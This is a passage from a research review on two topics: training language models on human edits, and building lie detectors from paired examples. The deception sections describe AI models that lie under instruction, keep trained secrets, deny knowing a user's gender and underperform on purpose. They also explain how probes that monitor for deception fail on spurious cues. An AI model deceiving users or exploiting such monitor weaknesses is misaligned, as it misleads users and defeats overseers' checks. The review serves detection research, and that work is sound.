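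Yu and colleagues increased the influence of the corrected words further. They replaced the plain sum with a weighted average over the unchanged tokens $y_u$ and the corrected tokens $y_c$:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

with $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$ and $\gamma = 5$. If a correction covers 8 of an answer's 64 tokens, those 8 have 12.5% of the total weight in a plain average and about 42% in this one. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer answers from getting higher scores. It also means that the shared opening no longer cancels exactly if the correction changes the number of tokens.

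Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the whole corrected answer, so an unchanged word counts as much as a corrected one. This probably affected an editing model in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Trained to imitate human edits, the model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback it received described clear faults. The researchers suspect that it learned to copy because human edits keep most of the original words. The copying stopped after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained to prefer a good edit to both the unchanged answer and a bad edit.

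### Correcting descriptions of images

Models that describe images often hallucinate, meaning they mention things the image doesn't contain or get details wrong. For *RLHF-V*, annotators corrected only the wrong segments in answers from Muffin, one such model. The data cover about 1,400 prompts, and the corrected answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

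Yu and colleagues then had people check 146 answers from each version of the model. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination.

| Training | Objects | All types |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin, no further training | 33.6 | 74.7 |
| Ordinary questions about images only | 34.3 | 65.1 |
| The same questions, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 57.5 |
| The same questions, then corrections with extra weight on corrected words | 21.9 | 55.5 |

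The paper's headline 34.8% reduction is the relative fall in object hallucinations, from 33.6 to 21.9. Across all types of hallucination, the relative fall is 26%, and half of it came from fine-tuning on ordinary image questions with human-written answers. The corrections, however, account for the whole improvement on objects. Giving corrected words extra weight reduced hallucinations by another 2 points, or three answers out of 146, so nearly all the benefit came from the pairs of original and corrected answers.

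The paper also compares corrections with rankings. The same model was trained on 2,200 pairs from another project, in which people had only marked the better of two answers. About 200 corrections reduced hallucinations as much as these rankings did. This is good evidence that a model learns more per example from small, targeted differences, although the datasets differ in other ways. For instance, the corrections were to Muffin's own answers, so they addressed the mistakes this model makes. In a cleaner test, people would rank and correct the same answers.

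Training had mixed effects on other abilities. The model's score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3, and its score for complex reasoning fell from 97.7 to 91.6.

### Feedback before editing

Many chatbot answers, unlike image descriptions, have no reference to be checked against, so people first have to agree on what is wrong with them. *HelpSteer3* therefore separates feedback from editing. Three to five annotators wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each answer, and the researchers kept the feedback from the three whose ratings agreed most. Other annotators then edited the answer to follow that feedback. The project recruited over 7,000 people in more than 80 countries and produced 14,461 edited answers.

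At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues had these answers edited again and, for 3,274 of them, kept the old and new edits as training pairs for the reward model. They point out that deleting text is easier than writing it. The edits that ignored the feedback shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the new edits lengthened them by 33.

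Another editing model, trained on the same human edits but shown no feedback, raised the score of a different chatbot's answers from 57.6 to 67.4 on AlpacaEval, a test with simple questions. Edits based on feedback raised it to 64.4. On the much harder questions of Arena Hard, the unedited answers scored 85.0, edits without feedback 84.5 and edits with feedback 86.4. The Arena Hard differences are about as large as the margin of error, but the results are consistent with a model that can improve simple answers but needs feedback to find the faults in difficult ones.

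The complete system improved a weaker chatbot more, raising its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8. In a small evaluation of a larger version of the system, people judged 16 edited answers better than the originals, 21 about the same and 7 worse. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

### Expert edits as a standard for writing

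Writing quality is even harder to define. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) defines it through experts' edits. It uses LAMP, a set of 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and edited by trained writers, with about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs and tested them on pairs from five sources.

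The best reward model chose the better text 74.3% of the time, averaged over the five sources, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o without special training. If every pair counts equally, the reward model's accuracy is about 70%. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that was not trained to judge quality.

| Test pairs | Number | Reward model | AI-text detector |
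|---|---|---|---|
| A human text and an AI text | 1,120 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Long texts, some by people and some by AI | 144 | 80.6 | 72.6 |
| LAMP paragraphs not used in training | 1,206 | 72.6 | 56.5 |
| Two human texts | 300 | 67.3 | 47.3 |
| Two AI answers, judged by a crowd | 1,959 | 51.0 | 48.4 |

The detector's perfect score in the first row shows that a model can pass this test without judging quality. The reward model may partly be doing the same, because the better text in its training pairs was always the one a person had edited. Any dataset whose edits all go in one direction, such as the harmful posts that editors made harmless, has this weakness. But the reward model must also have learned something else, since it did better than chance on pairs of human-written texts.

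The reward model also responds to single edits, although it was trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. When the researchers applied the experts' edits to a paragraph one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 with each edit. Nine professional writers then ranked versions of 100 new texts. The model's scores matched their preferences in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores for the two versions were more than a point apart.

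### Edits that users make for themselves

People also correct a chatbot's draft of an email or a medical note because they need to use it. Developers don't have to pay for these edits, and the users have a reason to get them right. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to learn from them. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, use the draft and the edited text as a DPO pair, or train the model to reduce the amount of editing.

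Imitation works well only if users finish the job. The analysis assumes that, whatever the draft, a user has at least probability $\gamma_{\min}$ of turning it into the ideal answer. If $\pi$ describes the model's drafts, $q \circ \pi$ the drafts after editing and $\pi_\star$ the ideal answers, then

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_\star \rVert \le (1 - \gamma_{\min})\, \lVert \pi - \pi_\star \rVert$$

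where the bars measure how much two sets of probabilities differ. With $\gamma_{\min} = 0.8$, at most a fifth of the original distance remains after editing. With $\gamma_{\min} = 0.1$, as much as 90% may remain, and a model that imitates the edits will keep that distance.

DPO depends on the direction of the edits. The analysis assumes that users change a worse answer into a better one more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much better it is. Users who make only small edits can meet this condition, because it limits only the ratio between the two kinds of edit, not their size. In theory, DPO can then learn to give the ideal answers if the data cover enough of the possible answers.

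The researchers tested this with simulated users, played by a language model that edited summaries and emails to fit hidden preferences, such as brevity or a question-and-answer style. Some users applied every preference in each edit, and others applied only a few at a time. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to edit the trained model's new answers, relative to the answers' length, so lower is better.

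| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitating partial edits hardly improved the summaries. With partial edits, DPO did better than imitation in both tasks, but DPO on full edits of summaries made the model worse than it was before training. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers trimmed the repetitions before scoring. Combining DPO with imitation worked very well for summaries but not for partly edited emails. Misra and colleagues conclude that no single method is always best.

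Real users also know things the model does not. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contain at least one "ungrounded" edit, which changes the clinical content in a way that the model's input doesn't support. For example, a clinician might add a laboratory result that arrived after the conversation. This makes the note more accurate, but a model trained on such notes learns to make up laboratory results.

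The real edits are private, so the researchers tested this on simulated ones. They had small models draft hospital summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written about the same patients. They then trained one of the small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, on these edits. Its score for matching the clinicians' medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but its accuracy relative to the patient's earlier notes fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Undoing the ungrounded edits before training prevented most of this loss.

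Nurse practitioners checked the summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, the model trained on the raw edits wrote a summary that was less well supported by the notes than the untrained model's. In nine, the model trained on the filtered edits wrote one that was at least as well supported as the untrained model's. Jeong and colleagues tested only imitation, but DPO would probably have the same problem, because the note with the unexplained result would be the preferred one in the pair.

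### What editors leave in the answers

People who correct a draft may anchor on it, keeping its structure and ideas even if a fresh answer would be better. Researchers could measure this by comparing corrected drafts with answers that other people write from scratch. None of these projects did that, but two show how a model trained on corrections can fail to learn about very different answers. Wang and colleagues excluded answers that most annotators found unhelpful, because these would need complete rewriting, so a model can't learn from their data when to start over. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that their reward model didn't properly reward the best human writing. They added 180 paragraphs by published writers to its training data before using it to compare language models with prize-winning authors.

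Editors can correct only the errors they notice. Measuring how many they miss would require another expert to search the edited answers for remaining errors, and none of these studies reports such a count. An error that stays in both versions mostly cancels in DPO, so the model learns little about it, but in imitation training the error is part of the target, so the model learns to repeat it.

**Length.** *HelpSteer3* provides direct measurements, which only partly support the idea that editors lengthen answers.

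| Kind of question | Edited answers | Original length (characters) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4,848 | 1,715 | +34 |
| Science and engineering | 1,196 | 1,609 | −28 |
| Programming | 3,548 | 2,244 | +782 |
| Languages other than English | 4,869 | 1,141 | −91 |
| All | 14,461 | 1,643 | +170 |

Programming answers account for all of the overall increase in length, while the other answers became about 28 characters shorter on average. The researchers think editors added comments, explanations and code for unusual cases.

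Training can lengthen answers more than the editors did. The complete editing system lengthened one chatbot's answers by 19%, from 2,200 to 2,614 characters. Without the reinforcement learning that stopped the copying, it lengthened them by only 4%. A developer who checks only the human edits for length could miss most of this increase.

Instructions can create a shared style, as they probably did in the long programming answers. The *HelpSteer3* guidelines encouraged reviewers to comment on whether the code had enough explanatory comments and followed Google's recommended practices. Training can also give writers a shared taste. The reward model based on expert edits agreed with the crowd's choices only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The crowd's choices may simply be inconsistent, since no other model tested exceeded 60% on those pairs, but ordinary users may also want something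 different from what trained writers want.

Individual style is hard to filter out. Jeong and colleagues tried to separate edits that any clinician would want from personal ones, such as a preference for bullet points or certain abbreviations. All three experts agreed on only 16 of 25 edits, and the researchers' automatic tagger matched the experts' verdict on 13. Removing the personal edits as well as the ungrounded ones made two of the three models' summaries more faithful to the notes but reduced how well they matched what clinicians wrote, so some of the edits that looked personal were apparently useful.

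### Does the editor have to be a person?

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) proposes CLAIR, a method in which a language model, rather than a person, minimally revises an answer to create the preference pair. The paper argues that this makes the training signal clearer because the two answers differ in fewer irrelevant ways. Essentially the same argument supports the corrections in *RLHF-V*, and it applies whether a person or a model makes the revision.

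The paper also notes that a preference pair shows only which answer is better, not whether either is good. In UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, about 80% of the preferred answers come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training that model to imitate these answers could make it worse. The paper proposes Anchored Preference Optimization, a training method that accounts for how good each answer is. Correcting the current model's own answers largely avoids the problem, but the corrections may become outdated when a stronger model replaces it.

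To find out whether the small difference or the human source matters more, researchers would need to have people and a language model revise the same answers by similar amounts, then train a chatbot on each set. None of these studies did this. *RLHF-V* is evidence that the small difference matters, since people produced both the corrections and the rankings it compared. The hospital summaries suggest that people may contribute knowledge more than editing skill. GPT-5.5 made every edit, but the details it added or corrected came from summaries that clinicians had written. Without those summaries, it could not have supplied facts missing from both the draft and the notes. Human editors are probably most valuable when they know or can check something that the model can't.

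Models may also undervalue what people write. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations from 11 participants on personal topics such as money and family. For each chatbot reply, participants saw the original and a second one that followed their stated preferences. They then wrote their own ideal answer, which could draw on both but not copy them, so these answers are rewrites rather than minimal edits.

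Ten of the 11 models tested favoured their own drafts over the participants' versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 slightly preferred the human ones. The paper doesn't define the measure behind this result, so the strength of these preferences is hard to judge. In a clearer test, the models predicted which of two answers a participant preferred, with each pair drawn from the original answer, the second answer and the participant's own. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

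GPT-4o showed a much stronger bias in the tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Given a human text and an AI text, it chose the human text, labeled as better in the benchmark, only 7.5% of the time. A developer who used such a model to check human corrections could discard many good ones.

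## Paired examples for detecting deception

Deception depends on what the speaker believes and wants as well as on the text, whereas the sentiment of a film review depends only on the text. An edit can make a statement false, but it can't by itself make the model that produces the statement deceptive. Researchers have still trained lie detectors on paired examples, with mixed results.

### Error, lie and deception

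The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definitions. To lie is to tell someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. So a lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it isn't deception. An error is a false statement that the speaker believes.

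Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a buyer, "This car passed its inspection in March." The same sentence can be any of the three:

- **Error:** the car failed, but the dealer's records wrongly list a pass and the chatbot relies on them.
- **Lie:** the records show that the car failed, and the chatbot says it passed in order to make the sale.
- **Deception without a lie:** the car did pass, but a mechanic found worn brakes in May. The chatbot mentions the pass so that the buyer will assume the brakes are fine, and the buyer does. Philosophers call a true statement used this way a palter.

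Changing "passed" to "failed" changes whether the sentence is true, but not what the chatbot has read or is trying to achieve.

Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. In one example, a student who cheated tells a dean that he didn't. He doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. The traditional definition requires an intention to deceive, so it doesn't count his denial as a lie, but some newer definitions count any assertion that the speaker believes to be false.

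AI researchers also differ on what counts as lying or deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its aim. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts as a lie any statement that contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant.

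If a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther and it says that the Earth is flat, this is a lie under the third definition. Under the second, it depends on whether the role changed what the model believes. Under the traditional definition, it isn't a lie, just as an actor who says false lines isn't lying. As with the codebook for sexism, the choice of definition determines many labels before anyone writes an example.

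All of these definitions assume that a model can have beliefs. Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two of them can often guess the third. If a hungry dog ignores a cupboard, it probably doesn't believe there is food inside. But nobody knows what desires, if any, to attribute to a language model, so its behaviour is compatible with many combinations of belief and desire. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are further statements, so it can't give evidence against its own words the way a person does when they call a bridge safe but refuse to cross it.

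### True and false statements

According to *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), Myle Ott and colleagues created the first sizeable dataset for detecting deception in text, paying Mechanical Turk workers to review imagined hotel stays. The researchers knew the reviews were deceptive because they had asked for invented ones, but the workers wrote them from scratch rather than editing existing text. Most pairs for testing language models come from templates or changed instructions, and few are free human edits.

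Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a set of 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled templates from tables. They changed "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" by taking the number from another row. For the scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true statements and then their opposites. Two people checked these, and the researchers removed 48 that at least one checker questioned.

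A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. The researchers ran each statement through a language model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from them whether the statement was true. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not learn facts about the test topic during training. Average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar classifier trained on BERT's representations of the same sentences reached only 54%, so the wording alone provided little information about whether a statement was true.

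The model was reading statements that others had written, so the probe detected something related to their truth. This isn't evidence about lying, despite the paper's title. In a second test, one of the models wrote 245 statements, and three people checked them. The best probe was right on 64% of these, or 71% after the researchers adjusted its threshold. The false statements were presumably mostly errors, since nobody had given the model a reason to lie.

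### Instructed pairs

Another design keeps the statement the same and changes the instruction before it. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used such "instructed pairs" in 2025. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated the design on a smaller model. They made each pair in four steps:

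1. They took a true statement from Azaria and Mitchell's data and cut its last five words, leaving, for example, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".
2. They wrote a conversation in which a user asks for a fact and the assistant's answer begins with these words.
3. They made two copies. The system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one and as deceptive in the other.
4. They ran the model on both copies and recorded its activations.

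The probe receives activations only for the unfinished fact, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in this example. The researchers exclude the system prompt because it contains the label, and a probe could succeed just by detecting the word "deceptive". They cut the end of the fact so that the model could still continue it truthfully or falsely. The 7 remaining tokens are identical in both copies, but their activations differ because the model's processing of each token depends on the tokens before it.

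The simplest kind of probe subtracts one average from another. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation in the deceptive copies and $\mu^-$ the average in the honest ones, then

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

is a direction in the space of activations, and the score of a new activation $x$ is $\theta^{\top}x$. Goldowsky-Dill's group mainly used logistic regression, which instead learns the weights that best separate the two groups. Either kind can score each token of an answer and then average the scores.

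The subtraction works like the cancellation of unedited words in CAD. As a rough approximation, suppose that each activation is the sum of a part $f$ that comes from the fact and a part $s$ that comes from the system prompt. Within a pair,

$$x^+ - x^- = (f + s^+) - (f + s^-) = s^+ - s^-$$

Both copies in a pair state the same fact, so it cancels and the probe can't learn anything about Pluto. The remaining difference contains everything that the instruction changed. That may include a plan to deceive, but it may also include the effect of an unusual instruction or of a word with bad associations. The pairs can't separate these because they always occur together. Neither copy contains a falsehood, and the researchers inserted the words themselves, so the label records only what they told the model to do.

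Goldowsky-Dill's group also made pairs that differ in the answer. Each of their 371 role-play scenarios describes a character with a reason to lie and includes a relevant question. One copy ends with an honest answer and the other with a deceptive one. Bajwa and Poesio call such pairs "content-defined" and the instructed pairs "context-defined".

### Eight probes and fifteen personas

Researchers usually report two measures for these detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranks every pair wrongly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold for flagging.

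Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. They used 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, with about 100 yes/no questions for each. Three models answered every question twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 answers. People wrote the first few questions and a language model wrote most of the rest. The first author then checked that the personas had answered falsely and the assistants correctly.

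A probe could get a perfect score on this form of the test by recognising the persona's system prompt, which precedes every false answer and no true one. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which both answers followed the persona's prompt. One-directional edits have the same flaw as the first test.

They also built three tests for spurious features that might accompany truth in the probes' training data. In each, the false answer has the feature and the true answer lacks it:

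- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a wrong answer next.
- **Persona's belief.** The prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express this belief.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

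The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. It leaves out two probes built from a single yes/no question and shows a version of the true-and-false-statement probe adapted to chats.

| Pairs used for training | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact after an "honest" or "dishonest" instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
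| Same fact after an "honest" or "untruthful" instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with an honest or deceptive answer | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructed answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True or false answer to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True or false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
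| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All of these probes did well when the two answers had different prompts. When the prompt was the same, two of them fell below chance, and both had been trained on pairs with different instructions. The two earlier probes that did best in the same-prompt test had been trained on pairs with the same prompt and different answers. This suggests that varying the answer is safer than varying the instruction. But the probes in the first two rows were trained on nearly identical pairs, and one fell to 0.438 while the other stayed at 0.824. These two probes use different layers and different methods of calculating the direction, so the choice of pairs doesn't fully explain the results.

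Obedience was the most common problem. An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe scored "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)" in about 97% of comparisons. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a false answer usually also breaks a rule, and the researchers think the probes learned to detect the broken rule.

Their new probe is trained on the usual true and false statements, plus questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The false answer to these questions follows the instructions and is likely, but it is still labeled "false". Like leaving "horror" in an edited film review, this makes a cue occur with both labels. The probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since its training data targeted two of the three features. Its score of 0.976 with the same persona prompt is better evidence, because its training data contained no such personas.

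The researchers don't think they have found every spurious feature. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three feature tests but scored only 0.171 on answers with the same persona prompt, so something else must have caused the low score.

### Lying without being told to

Most training pairs come from models told to lie, whereas a deployed model would lie without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of lying in Llama 3.1 70B. In both settings, the system prompt describes a situation and gives the true fact. The instructed version tells the model to be honest or deceptive, while the spontaneous version only gives it an incentive to deceive. A second language model labelled the spontaneous answers.

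| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better (0.980) than probes trained on other data and tested on spontaneous deception (0.893). Part of that gap arises because spontaneous deception is harder to detect, even for a probe trained on it. Relative to the best result on each test, the probes trained on spontaneous deception kept 98% of the accuracy and the others kept about 96%.

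The difference was much larger when probes had to distinguish fabrication (inventing something false) from omission (leaving out something important). Probes trained on instructed examples identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous examples identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves fainter traces, so a probe that can detect faint traces will also detect obvious ones. Luikham also suggests that the noisier labels of the spontaneous examples kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. The study covers only one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios. A person who relabelled 120 answers agreed with the judge on 85% of the fabrication verdicts and 82% of the omission verdicts.

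Cooney and colleagues studied deception that comes from training. They first tested detectors on 31 models they had prompted to lie about trivia, then on 13 they had trained to keep a secret. One of the trained models assumes the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The table gives median results for three detectors. After the model answers, the detector in the last row asks it 50 unrelated yes/no questions and looks for a pattern in the replies.

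| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Balanced accuracy: trained | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from instructed pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instructed-pair probe looks useless by balanced accuracy, but it still ranks a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Part of its failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. An earlier probe also had a threshold problem. Goldowsky-Dill's group reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney's group found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

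Training isn't the only cause of the drop. When a system prompt told an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender, the instructed-pair probe was still close to chance. Denying that you know something may be too different from stating a false fact. The "Did you lie?" probe did much better on the prompted model (0.85), so training probably caused its drop.

### When the label itself is in doubt

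*Liars' Bench* (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, late 2025) collects lies from prompted and trained models. According to Cooney and colleagues, detectors' balanced accuracy was close to chance in many of its settings. A poor score might mean that the detector missed real lies, or that some statements labeled as lies were not lies.

Researchers can't read a model's beliefs directly, so they usually infer them from its other answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses transcripts from *Liars' Bench*, counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. This definition rules out ignorance but assumes the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes.

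Smith and colleagues give evidence that this assumption can fail. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They argue that the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest error. Prompts that told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

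Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false answer is deceptive. In one test, the system prompt makes the model a secret service agent, and the president asks whether any documents are missing. Gemini answered falsely, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

A false answer can also be a compromise between instructions. In an early version of one *Liars' Bench* setting, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A model trying to deceive the user would not have added that explanation. The benchmark's creators have since revised the setting.

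A false answer can be a reflex rather than a strategy. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be similar. Smith and colleagues recommend distinguishing reflex from strategy by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden may just have learned that whining opens the door. This is more likely if it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical.

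For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and at first labelled them by simple signs, such as a changed answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information, about 25% of them changed. Some models had changed their answers more or less at random, and this was at first labelled as lying to please the user.

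Cooney's group tried to avoid these problems by keeping only cases in which the model stated its secret in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They also checked that the secret affected new tasks, such as the French translation. One of the two models showed the intended assumption about gender in 78% of these tasks, and the other did in 60%. But they point out that this approach is circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore contain only lies that someone can already detect another way. It also favours detectors that read the chain of thought, and a language model that read it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

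### Would better pairs be enough?

Von Klinski's new probe supports the view that many failures come from badly designed pairs. So does *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play pairs and tested it on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The probe transferred poorly, but when restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on the test setting. So the role-play pairs contained a useful signal mixed with spurious ones. Choosing those components, however, required labelled examples from the test setting, which an auditor looking for a new kind of deception wouldn't have. A language model that chose components without such examples recovered only part of the benefit.

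The pairs in Hopkins's study could be much improved. In one, the honest copy is a one-line question about whether a television personality went to prison, while in the lying copy a local man tells a longer story before asking the same thing. A detector could learn the difference in length or tone instead of the difference in honesty. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify answers as lies or not, which raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types, AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike on the surface, such as two kinds of claimed inability.

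Adding more kinds of examples has not solved the problem. In NLI, training on more types of edits improved accuracy on new text, but Hopkins's group saw no such benefit from combining datasets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) provides honest and dishonest prompts for several types of deception. When Cooney's group trained the instructed-pair probe on this data, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which is more optimistic about probes in general, varied the number of scenario families from 1 to 28 with the amount of training data fixed. More families gave a clear gain in only 16 of 108 comparisons.

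These results are consistent if what a probe learns depends on which cues the pairs separate. If every lie in the pairs breaks an instruction, the probe will still learn to associate lying with breaking instructions after a hundred more such scenarios are added. Adding one format in which lies follow instructions can remove this shortcut, but the researcher has to suspect it first. Better pairs also can't correct a wrong label. If a persona has changed what a model believes, even a perfectly matched pair will train the probe to classify an honest error as a lie.

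### What human editors could vary

In the car example, an editor could keep the chatbot's reply the same and change the situation around it. The reply in every row below is "This car passed its inspection in March."

| What happened in March | What the chatbot has read | Listener | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car passed | It passed | Buyer | Honest |
| The car failed | It passed | Buyer | An error |
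| The car failed | It failed | Buyer | A lie, if the chatbot wants the buyer to believe it |
| The car passed | It passed, but had worn brakes in May | Buyer | A palter, if the chatbot wants to hide the brakes |
| The car failed | It failed | Trainee in a sales exercise | Role-play |

The chatbot knows the same things in the first two rows, because only the outside world differs. A lie detector should therefore give both rows the same score. If it doesn't, it must be using something other than the chatbot's belief. The second and third rows contain the same false sentence, but the chatbot has read different records, so a detector that responds only to falsehood can't tell them apart.

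An editor could change the chatbot's motive by adding or removing a commission for selling the car. The commission should appear with honest answers as well as lies, or a probe will learn to treat mentions of money as a sign of deception. If the chatbot writes its own replies, this edit also provides evidence about whether it deceives strategically. Suppose it falsely says that the car passed inspection in 30 of 100 conversations with a commission, and in 5 of the same 100 without one. A fixed reflex wouldn't explain the difference, though the chatbot might be taking the commission as a hint about which role to play.

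A pair can vary the listener, who could be a buyer, a colleague who has already read the records, or a buyer who says a mechanic will check the car tomorrow. If a chatbot lies only when nobody can check, its deception looks more strategic than reflexive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly recommends comparing situations with different incentives and levels of oversight.

None of these edits guarantees that the model believes what the editor wrote. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see certain prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most prompts from a well-known honesty benchmark as much less plausible than prompts written by real developers. Editors could therefore change one fact in a real prompt. The result should look less like a test than an invented spy story does. Researchers would still need to ask the model neutrally about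 that fact and drop cases where the model had misunderstood or disbelieved it.

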